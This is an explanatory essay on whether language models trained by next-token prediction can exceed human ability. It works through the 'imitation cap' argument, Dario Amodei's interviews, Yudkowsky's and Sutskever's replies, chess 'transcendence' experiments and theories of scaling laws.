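# Can next-token prediction exceed human level? Dario Amodei's 2023 answer and the debate since

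## Why might a model trained on human text be limited to human ability?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers begin by training the model to predict existing writing, such as web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. People wrote nearly all of that material, so one might expect a program that learns to continue it as humans would to end up about as capable as those humans, but no more so.

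In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the objection to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Patel introduced it with "So you could argue that", so the exchange does not show that he held the view himself. Sutskever granted that it looks right "on the surface" but disputed it. Five months later Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Several of Amodei's remarks bear on the objection, although Patel never states it outright in the published transcript.

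### How a language model learns

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text roughly a word or part of a word long. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, according to *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022). In next-token prediction, a model is given some text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

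*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training process. Developers start with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. They run a passage through it, compare its predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, compute a penalty, and adjust the weights to make the passage slightly more probable. They repeat this over a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the model it produces, before any further training, is called a base model.

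The penalty is the loss. For a passage of T tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, in view of the tokens before it. Suppose a predictor gave the right word a probability of 1/2. Its penalty for that word is 1 bit. If it gave the next right word only 1/4, the penalty there is 2 bits, and the loss over the two words is the average, 1.5 bits. Complete confidence in the right word costs nothing. A predictor with no knowledge at all, which spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, would have a loss of about 15.6 bits.

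Many authors report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.5 bits is a perplexity of about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. The loss is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy", sometimes with a different logarithm base.

The unit is the bit because the same sum gives the length of the shortest file the model could compress the text into, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Greene tried this on news articles from 2026, which came out after the models he used. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, and the standard compression program gzip reduced the articles to 3.03. A Qwen3 model with 600 million weights reached 0.80, one with 4 billion reached 0.66, and one with 14 billion reached 0.60. These figures leave out the size of the models themselves, which are much larger than the articles. The improvement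 with size fits what researchers call scaling laws, in which loss falls smoothly as model size, data and computing power grow.

Developers usually train the base model further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and the developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that Sutskever described to Patel, people's judgments train a reward function, which then scores the model's output automatically. The score can also be a verifiable reward, which comes from checking the result, for instance by running a software test or verifying a proof. With either kind of score, nobody has to demonstrate the behaviour first, as *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) points out for helpful answers. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes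 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when explaining what the loss measures.

### The imitation cap

The imitation cap is the claim that a model trained to predict human text cannot become more capable than humans. As an argument it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards a model for matching human text.
2. The best possible match behaves as the writers do.
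3. The writers show only human ability.
4. So the model can reach human ability and no more.

The online post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* presents this argument before rejecting it ("GPT-N" stands for some future model in OpenAI's GPT series). Pretraining never penalises a model for lacking knowledge or abilities that no writer had. For example, nobody today knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it appears nowhere on the internet, and a model could predict the whole internet without knowing it. The same is true of proofs of theorems that are too hard for any living mathematician.

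The argument assumes that training rewards a match with human text. That is a fair description of pretraining if humans wrote the text, but a poor one of RL, where an attempt's score doesn't depend on whether it resembles human writing. The argument in its plain form therefore covers only base models. Some people would extend it. A commenter under the GPT-N post allowed that a model with RLHF could become much stronger than a human, but thought that the intelligence of the feedback process would still limit how far it could improve. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has since made a version of the objection too.

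The premise about the best possible match has some mathematical support. Averaged over many passages, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies with which writers continue the text. Suppose that of all the people who write "The capital of Australia is", 70% continue with "Canberra" and 30%, wrongly, with "Sydney". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 is more accurate about the capital, but its average loss is 2.0 bits because its loss is very high each time a writer makes the mistake. Pretraining would push the second model back towards the first.

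The arithmetic alone doesn't show that a model will behave as the writers do, because it covers only text like the training text, and people also ask models questions that no one has written about before. The premise therefore includes a guess that the model will still act like a plausible human writer on such questions. Real models also never reach the minimum loss, so the cap holds for them only if their errors leave them no more skilled than the writers.

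The premise is also only about output. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares pretraining with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making every human thought about reproduction. Similarly, "predict the next token" describes the pressure that formed the model but doesn't specify what computation happens inside it. Someone who thinks models are limited to human ability can accept this, because their claim is that the model's answers will be no better than human answers, whatever produces them.

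The argument for a human limit starts from the claim that writers show only human ability, which is almost self-evident for any single sentence that a person composed unaided. But the argument also assumes that predicting a text requires no more ability than writing it, and these are different tasks. The writer of a detective novel knows from the start who the murderer is, while a reader asked to name the murderer one page before the reveal has to work it out. Whether this difference matters is probably the central question in the dispute over pretraining.

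### Three meanings of "human level"

People who argue about whether models are limited to human ability often leave "human" undefined. It can mean the typical writer, the best individual in a field, or everything humans have worked out together, and the conclusion depends heavily on which one they mean.

The premises do not support a cap at the level of the typical writer. The training text includes the work of excellent physicists, and a model with a low loss on physics papers has to continue them roughly as a physicist would. The premises do support the claim that output quality depends on the quality of the writer the prompt suggests, so the same model would continue a careless forum post carelessly.

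*GPTs are predictors not imitators*, another online essay, poses a puzzle about someone sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. Does the difficulty of this task top out at ordinary human intelligence, or at the intelligence of the smartest person who ever wrote any of that text? Even if the limit is the best individual in each field, a model could still equal the best tax lawyer at tax law and the best organic chemist at organic chemistry, which no one person does. Another commenter under the GPT-N post observed that human experts specialise, so a system that matched each of them in their own field would be far more capable than any particular person, even if it gained nothing from combining the fields.

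The examples of the virus genome and the unproved theorems use the most generous standard of human ability, which is everything humans have worked out together. A model capped at this level could know everything in the libraries but could not discover anything new. The boundary is blurry, though. Two published findings may together imply a third that no one has noticed because no one has read both papers. Humans have not worked out the third finding, but the training text contains everything needed to infer it. To know whether pretraining alone could advance science, we would need to know whether the cap rules out such findings, and we can't tell from the premises as they stand.

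### Hard and soft caps

The cap described so far is a hard one, meaning that a model cannot exceed the human standard however long developers train it. Online discussion of Sutskever's reply also includes an argument for a soft cap, under which models can pass the human standard but then improve much more slowly.

The argument is that copying is easier than discovering. Many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, but very few people in history could have invented it. Human language records what people have already found out about the world, so a model trained on it can learn the results of centuries of observation with little effort. To go beyond that record, the model or its users would have to run experiments and learn by trial and error, and each new piece of knowledge would take far more work than learning what was already known. A developer could eventually get past the frontier of human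 knowledge by running a thousand copies of a model as artificial researchers, but on this view it would be expensive and would not happen suddenly.

One clear case of a base model beating the chosen human standard would refute the hard cap. It would not refute the soft cap, which is a claim about pace and can only be tested by comparing progress before and after the human frontier. The soft cap is also less specific to next-token prediction, because its reasoning applies to any learner that starts from human knowledge, including human scientists and models trained with RL.

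### What a cap would mean for forecasts

Forecasters care about this question because much of their work extrapolates from scale. Scaling laws let a developer estimate how far the loss will fall with a given amount of computing power, and Kaplan notes that researchers then use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls progress in training better compressors key to understanding the course of AI as a whole.

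If human ability were a hard cap, a model's loss could keep falling as it imitated people more exactly, but its ability would level off at the human standard. Beyond that point, a company could still gain from running its models faster, more cheaply or in more copies, but pretraining on a larger scale would not make them more capable.

The question has become more pressing because base models have recently been improving faster. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed set of its own code that it held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, some seven times faster. A forecaster who believes in a hard cap should expect base models to reach human level sooner,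 but not to exceed it. One who believes in a soft cap should expect fast gains up to the frontier of human knowledge and a marked slowdown after it. If there is no cap of either kind, human level itself gives no reason to expect progress to slow there.

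## What did Amodei say in August 2023, and where did Patel press him?

In his August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, which lasts almost two hours, Patel never asks Amodei whether imitating people limits a model to human ability. He comes closest when he asks what the explanation would be if scaling stopped working before models reached human level. Readers have to infer Amodei's view of the imitation cap from his answers to several other questions. Some of those answers count against the cap, but others are compatible with it.

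### What predicting the next word requires

When Patel asked how he had settled on training on language, Amodei said that predicting the next word involves a great deal of structure. If a text contains "two plus two equals", predicting the next word requires knowing that the answer is four. If Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck takes it away while she isn't looking, continuing the story requires working out what Mary believes. Psychologists use stories like this to test children's theory of mind, in this case whether they understand that other people can hold false beliefs. A good enough predictor would have to solve all of these problems, so Amodei planned to scale up as far as possible, saying "There's kind of no limit to it."

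In that remark, "it" may mean the structure in text or how far developers can usefully scale. The examples are things that most schoolchildren can do. They are good evidence that prediction can force a model to acquire abilities and not just phrases, but not that those abilities exceed those of the people who wrote the text.

Amodei's remark about Einstein is also consistent with a cap at the level of the best individuals. He said that the scaling laws were already starting to bend, so that loss was falling more slowly, but that each remaining bit might matter more. The last bits might separate a physics paper as Einstein would have written it from one by some other physicist. A model that captured them would write like Einstein, which is far above the typical writer but still within that cap.

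Amodei came closest to contradicting the cap when he described what models could already do. He thought they might be superhuman, or close to it, at constrained writing, such as a page that never uses the letter E. They had also become fluent in Base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits, which he had never learned. They seemed to him like interns in most areas, but he thought they might be better than anyone at Anthropic in a few. If he was right, models had already passed the level of the typical writer in some areas by 2023, which rules out a cap at that level. The Base64 example is weaker evidence against the other versions of the cap, because computers produce nearly all the Base64 on the internet, and the argument for the cap assumes that people wrote the text.

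### What he would blame if scaling stalled

Amodei thought it very unlikely that the scaling laws would stop. If progress did stall, he would first suspect a shortage of data or computing power, or a network design that could not use text from far back in a document. If none of those was the cause, he would conclude that next-word prediction was a flawed training target.

His reason was that the loss weights every token equally, although some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the crucial step in a difficult program, and that a model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.5 to 0.99. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0001 bits per token. An improvement of 0.001 bits per token in predicting ordinary word choice would lower the loss ten times as much. Training could therefore mostly improve the prediction of common, unimportant patterns, and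 Amodei worried that "the signal" would be "drowned out in the noise". He did not expect this to happen, but it was the explanation he would give.

Amodei's two remarks, about rare tokens and Einstein, describe the same feature of the loss. If the most valuable abilities account for only a tiny part of the loss, a model with a very low loss must have them, but training rewards them only weakly. Whether pretraining produces them in practice depends on how low developers can afford to push the loss.

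Patel then asked what could replace next-token prediction. "I think then you would have to go for some kind of RL," Amodei replied. He mentioned human feedback, training against an objective, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles. The drawback is that someone has to design the scoring, whereas text already contains the next token. He also said developers were "a little bit lucky" that predicting the next word brings the other abilities they need. He said nothing had guaranteed this.

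RL came up again when Patel asked about long tasks, on which the models of 2023 tended to lose coherence. Amodei expected RL to fix this without much more computing power. In 2020 he had wondered whether models of that period should get as much RL as pretraining, but by 2023 he thought he had underestimated how much models learn from text alone. He now saw RL as a fallback and as a way to teach models longer tasks, but he never said that RL would be what took them past human ability.

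### Why scaling works

Patel first asked why training a model with enough computing power and varied data makes it intelligent. Amodei said that nobody knew, and that it was "almost entirely an empirical fact".

Amodei offered a guess about why larger models are better, but warned that it wasn't rigorous. He suggested that language has a few very common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones. A small model would learn the common patterns, and each tenfold increase in scale would capture more of the rarer ones. He said it was still unclear why the improvement is so smooth.

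He also said that developers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but not when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to forecast than a particular day. Some jumps in ability may also be less sudden than they look. As a model learns to add, the probability it gives to the right answer can climb from one in a million to one in a thousand while its answers are still nearly always wrong. The penalty on that token falls from about 20 bits to 10, but the score on a test that counts correct answers would barely change.

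Amodei's admission that nobody knows why scaling works does little to weaken a forecast of next year's loss, because people can use a regularity that has held over many orders of magnitude before they understand it. But without a mechanism, they can't tell where the regularity will end. When Lex Fridman also asked about this in a November 2024 podcast interview, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei granted that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years would be like the last ten.

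The loss would keep falling even if imitation capped models at human level, so the scaling laws can't settle the dispute, however reliable they are. The trend in models' abilities is better evidence for Amodei's view, though it is rougher. He said that a few years earlier one could plausibly have argued that models would never reason or program, but by 2023 they had begun to do both. That is a reason to doubt the next claim of a permanent barrier, but all of those gains were within the human range, so they don't show that the trend will continue beyond it.

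Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a break in early 2026 in the loss figures that OpenAI published that November. A forecaster who had extended the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have been badly wrong within months. The figures don't show that the scaling laws failed, because they plot loss against date, not computing power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would also like to see loss plotted against computing power. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data.

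The same figures support Amodei's distinction between loss and abilities. Pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. Loss is still informative, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well it tracks the performance people perceive. But the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the figures came out that nobody had said in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

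A trend over time can also combine several causes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12.0 times more efficient in its use of computing power, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the same holds at larger scale, which they did not test, much of the apparent law of progress comes from people finding and filtering better text.

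### Do newer theories explain the scaling laws?

Theories explain parts of the scaling laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the one closest to Amodei's guess. It relates the fall in loss with more data to two measurable properties of text. The first is that the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n to the power −β. The second is that the remaining reducible uncertainty about the next token shrinks as n to the power −γ when a predictor can use n preceding tokens.

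With P tokens of training data, random noise in the measured connections is about 1/√P, so a model can't detect connections fainter than that. The greatest distance at which context is useful therefore grows as P to the power 1/(2β), and the loss follows:

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Here H∞ is the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited context. If β is 1 and γ is 0.3, a hundred times more data would let the model use context ten times further back, which would halve the gap between its loss and H∞. When the team trained small models on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, the measured slopes closely matched the predictions. The team describes its theory as the first to predict such exponents for natural language, but has not tested it on models anywhere near commercial size.

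*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) traces the regularity to the network, through a mechanism that doesn't need a long tail of patterns in the data. Language models use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities. To become nearly certain of something, a model has to make those scores very large, and the training signal weakens as it gets closer to certainty. In the paper's toy models, the loss then falls as training time to the power −1/3, so halving it takes eight times as long. The researchers found similar exponents in Pythia, a family of open language models.

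*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) addresses model size. A network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. Widening the network reduces the interference. The paper's predictions matched four families of open models and, again, depended little on how common each feature is.

Researchers have now proposed several mechanisms, and they disagree about whether the power law begins in the data. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), simplified mathematical models give good support to the popular view that it does, but it is unclear how well these models represent real language modelling. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling from how word frequencies fall off in text, but does not explain why language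 has these power laws. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, still call first-principles explanations "limited even in simple settings".

Amodei's "we still don't know" is therefore somewhat out of date about the loss. But these theories change little about the imitation cap, because they predict how quickly a model approaches the best possible prediction of its text, not what such a model could do.

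### Patel's challenges

Patel said that if someone had described Claude 2 to him in 2018, he would have called it human-level intelligence. Yet Claude 2, Anthropic's model in August 2023, clearly wasn't at human level, so he asked why a model with such impressive test results did not have general intelligence.

Amodei said that this had surprised him too. He recalled diagrams that place the village idiot and Einstein close together on a long scale of intelligence, which suggest that AI would pass through the human range quickly. Instead, he saw a wide human range that models enter at different times for different skills. They could write a sonnet in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, but they made "really dumb mistakes" in proving fairly simple theorems. This description is reasonable, but it explains little about why models are better at some skills than others. It does mean that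 models won't pass human level at a single moment, and that a limit could hold in one field and not in another.

Amodei found Patel's question about discoveries harder to answer. Patel said the models had memorised almost all human knowledge but had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would connect one paper's finding about a symptom with another paper's finding and see a possible cure. This objection is close to the most generous version of the imitation cap, which sets the limit at everything humans have worked out.

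Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought that the models were not yet skilled enough and that scaling would change this. But he acknowledged the strength of the objection that so much extra knowledge should have been an advantage even at modest skill, and said "I don't really have an answer to that." He expected discoveries to come first in biology, because discovery there depends on knowing many facts, while physics depends more on thinking up a formula. Models already knew the facts, he said, and were "just on the cusp" of being able to combine them. This answered the objection only with a forecast, though one that later events could prove wrong.

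Patel also asked whether it was worrying that models needed so much training data and were still below human level. By Amodei's rough figures, a person hears or reads hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while a model trains on hundreds of billions to trillions. The models were also perhaps 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the brain, comparing weights with synapses, which made the gap more puzzling. He suggested that people might make up the difference with images, but called the mismatch one of the remaining mysteries. "I don't think it matters," he concluded, because the models' abilities were what counted and they did not seem far from human.

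That reply is sound on the question of the cap, since a slow learner may still go further than a fast one. It is less convincing if the text runs out, because a learner that needs thousands of times more words than a person could use up what people have written before it surpasses them. Amodei expected developers to find or generate enough data, but he declined to say how.

### What he kept and what he revised

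He was more forthcoming in November 2024, when he told Fridman that developers could use models to generate new training data. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. He also mentioned reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and which developers train with RL.

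In the same interview, Amodei said his "strong instinct" was that there is no ceiling below the level of humans. He guessed that the ceiling above that level depends on the field. In biology he saw a lot of room for improvement, because each specialist understands only a small part of a very complex system and struggles to combine it with what others know. In settling conflicts between people, the best possible performance might be only slightly better than what humans already manage. This kind of limit comes from the problem and would apply to any learner, unlike the imitation cap. Amodei was talking about scaling together with new training methods, so we can't tell from this what he thought prediction could do alone. He repeated his long-tail explanation, this time with an analogy to electrical noise, and called it "pure speculation".

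When Patel interviewed him again in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that a few ingredients matter much more than clever techniques. These include computing power, plenty of varied data, and a training objective that can keep scaling. Next-token prediction is one such objective and RL is another, so on his account the success of RL confirmed what he had always thought.

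Still, his emphasis had changed by 2026. In 2023 he had treated RL as a fallback, or as an addition that would need little extra computing power, but he now described it as a second stage that improved with scale just as pretraining had. He said that scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. This means each equal gain takes several times more training than the last, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier expectation that RL would need little computing power. Patel pointed out that RL had no publicly known scaling law, unlike pretraining.

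Amodei still thought the need for so much data was a real puzzle that probably didn't matter, but he had a new explanation for it. He had been sceptical of analogies with biology in 2023, but now he suggested that training a model lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a person starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, while a model starts from random weights.

Amodei said in 2023 that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel later granted that this forecast had come true, but he was unsatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work.

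By then Amodei put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Apart from disruptions such as a war over Taiwan, his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery, or writing a novel. Patel objected that people improve at tasks whether or not the results can be easily checked, so this emphasis on checking suggested that Amodei did not really believe the models generalise. Amodei answered that they already generalised a good deal from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't, and that this was why he was almost sure. If he was wrong, he expected models to master every task that can be checked but only some of the others.

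## Can prediction alone take a model beyond the people who wrote its text?

Amodei's examples of what prediction requires, such as adding two and two, are things the writers of the text could do themselves. In April 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that prediction can also require abilities the writers lack. His essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* casts doubt on two premises of the imitation cap, that a model matching human text as closely as possible would behave like the writers and that the writers show only human ability.

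### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Someone can easily write a line by picking 89 and 97, multiplying them, and putting 8,633 first. But a reader who sees only 8,633 has to factor it to know what comes next. If the smaller prime always comes first, a predictor that knows this but can't factor has 24 candidates. If it spreads its probability evenly over them, its penalty is about 4.6 bits, while a predictor that can factor has no penalty. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy, but the factoring is so hard that much of the internet's encryption relies on that difficulty.

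Yudkowsky argued that training keeps penalising a model for failing to factor large numbers, even though nobody writing the list needed that skill. He did not expect GPT models to be able to do this. Predicting less artificial text can also require skills its writers didn't need. A scientific paper's results section records what an experiment found, and a news story records what happened that day, so their writers didn't have to foresee either. A model that could fill in the results from a description of the method would be forecasting experiments, which even the best scientists do unreliably. Text therefore contains information about the world as well as a sample of what people can work out in their heads.

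In these cases, a better predictor also writes better answers. Given 8,633, for example, it writes the factor 89. But when it predicts ordinary human mistakes, its answers can be worse than it is capable of. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors. She makes those errors when she plays that person, but that doesn't make her equally error-prone. Likewise, a base model that could recognize a writer's mistake would still reproduce it when continuing that writer's text, and its users would need some other way to get the better answer. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger against a limit on what a model can learn than against a limit on what it will write by default.

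One long reply in the comments accepted that human ability does not limit the training task, but disputed Yudkowsky's conclusion, which he called "naked mathematical truth", that the task is harder than being a human. The commenter pointed out that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Comparing the two tasks requires stating a level of performance. Even then, the comparison may not be very informative, since people and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task.

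The commenter also rejected the inference that models trained on a different and harder task probably don't think as humans do, arguing that knowing what would minimise the loss is little help in predicting what a system with limited size and data will learn. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the claim that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text, and he agreed that the broader comparison would be false.

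His narrower claim, the one that matters for the cap, still holds, but it establishes only that the training pressure continues past human level. Another commenter saw no reason to think that a model of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, would ever predict well enough for this to matter. A model can also be good at prediction and weak at nearly everything else. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were already better than people at next-token prediction, yet those models were far behind people at most intellectual work.

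### Asking for someone wiser

Patel put the objection to Sutskever a month before Yudkowsky's essay. Sutskever answered that if a base model is "smart enough", a user can ask it what "a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Such a person may not exist, he said, but the model could probably extrapolate how they would behave.

When Patel asked where the model would get that insight, Sutskever replied, "From the data of regular people." He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas cause what they write, so a model that predicts the writing well enough must have learned something about those causes. It could then work out what someone with an unusual combination of characteristics would do, including someone with far greater mental ability than other people. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

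This argument is more convincing for new combinations of traits than for greater ability. A model might well combine one writer's knowledge of chemistry with another's patience, but predicting that a wiser person would find a proof doesn't produce the proof. The prompt is also a problem. When a text on the internet presents the words of a supremely wise being, an ordinary person made them up, so the most faithful continuation is an ordinary person's idea of wisdom. The argument therefore depends mostly on Sutskever's condition that the model be smart enough. A prompt can draw out ability that the model already has, and Yudkowsky's essay gives a reason why prediction might have produced that ability. Neither Sutskever nor Yudkowsky offered an experiment.

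### Outplaying the players in the training data

Chess is a good place to test this because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the games of weak players and measured how well the models played. They introduced the term "transcendence" for when a model outperforms every expert whose examples it was trained on. An "expert" here is anyone who supplied training data, regardless of skill.

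They begin with a result that favours the imitation cap. Suppose that k experts all answer the same questions equally often. The model with the lowest possible loss then gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. Write R for the average score, f̂ for the model and f₁ to f_k for the experts:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Under these assumptions, the cap can be proved if the model picks its answers according to the probabilities it has learned, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

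Users don't have to let it do that. Most language models have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before the program picks a token. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and 10% choose each of six blunders. At temperature 1, the model matches these frequencies and plays the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the rule squares each probability. The best move gets 0.16 and the blunders get 0.01 each, or 0.06 together, so the model plays the best move 0.16/0.22 of the time, about 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always plays the most likely move, which here is the best one.

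Low temperature thus works like a vote among the players. Some players who find the best move in one position will blunder in the next, where others get it right. A model that follows the most popular choice each time can beat any of them over a whole game.

The vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players fall for the same trap and 40% avoid it, a model that copies them faithfully is right 40% of the time. Lowering its temperature to 0.5 reduces that to about 31%, and near zero it is almost never right.

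The team used about a billion games people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. It was not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The team had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

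At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. At temperature 1 they did not outperform those players, which is what the theorem predicts. For the model with the 1000 cut-off, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this uneven gain if the model were avoiding occasional blunders and otherwise playing much as before.

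After about 15 moves nearly every position is new, so the vote cannot be a literal count of what other players did there. The model has to generalise from similar positions, so it must have learned a good deal about chess from the text of the games.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest its data were too uniform, and they found that moves in common positions did vary less in the 1500 dataset. On their account, a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. Presumably players rated 1500 tend to miss the same things. This explanation fits the theory, but three cut-offs are too few to establish it.

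The experiment shows that a model can outperform the best individual in its training data. It is much weaker evidence that a model can outperform the best individuals in the world. The method had already stopped working at a rating of 1500, which is what Lichess gives a newcomer. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can devise solutions no human expert could.

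### Three ways to surpass the sources

Voting is one way for a group to do better than its members. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it skill denoising and adds two others, skill selection and skill generalization. To study them, the team invented a large network of facts about fictional entities, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about these facts, making some errors, and the team trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs.

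In the denoising test, each expert might know as little as 20% of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, because about 20 experts agree on each right answer while the other 80 scatter their errors over many wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model did little better than a single expert. The researchers made the errors independent by design and note that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Denoising can take a model past the typical writer and, where errors are independent, past the best individual. But it only picks out answers that many people already give, so it can't take a model past everything humans have worked out.

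Skill selection depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's, and that each field's specialist wrote 90% of the text about it. A model that copies this text faithfully is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 82%, in both fields, while each specialist averages 50% across the two. The model can do this without low-temperature sampling because the theorem behind the cap assumes that everyone answers every question equally often, which is not the case here. Selection lets a model beat any individual on breadth, but in this example the lawyer is still better at law. The model also stays within what humans have worked out, since some expert already knows each answer.

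Skill generalization concerns questions that no expert in the data can answer. Suppose one expert knows which company employs a certain woman, and another knows which city that company is in. Neither can name the city where she works, but a model can if it has learned both facts and how to chain them. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to chain facts if it favours simple solutions and chaining is simpler than memorising every combined answer.

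Of the three, only generalization could take a model past everything humans have worked out, and only if implications nobody has noticed count as not yet worked out. Patel asked Amodei about this kind of connection when he said that models had made no discoveries. Chaining two facts in an invented network is much easier than finding a cure in the medical literature, where some of the facts are wrong and nothing indicates which two belong together. But it does show that training on prediction alone can take a model past the cap.

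### Does a falling loss lead to superhuman ability?

The main evidence about prediction at much larger scale comes from the loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes there that the many methods of modern AI are "mostly harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor. On this view, RL and other later training draw out abilities that pretraining already created.

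He ties particular abilities to particular losses. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Raschka's account of the calculation shows that these numbers use natural logarithms, so 0.99 is about 1.43 bits per token. The probability that the model typically gave to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. If the rise from 40% to 47% separates GPT-4 from a model that does important mathematics, Amodei was right that the last bits of loss might matter most.

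The claim matters more given the recent pace. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the rate that Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, measured for 2022 to 2025. At the rate since February 2026, it would take about one year.

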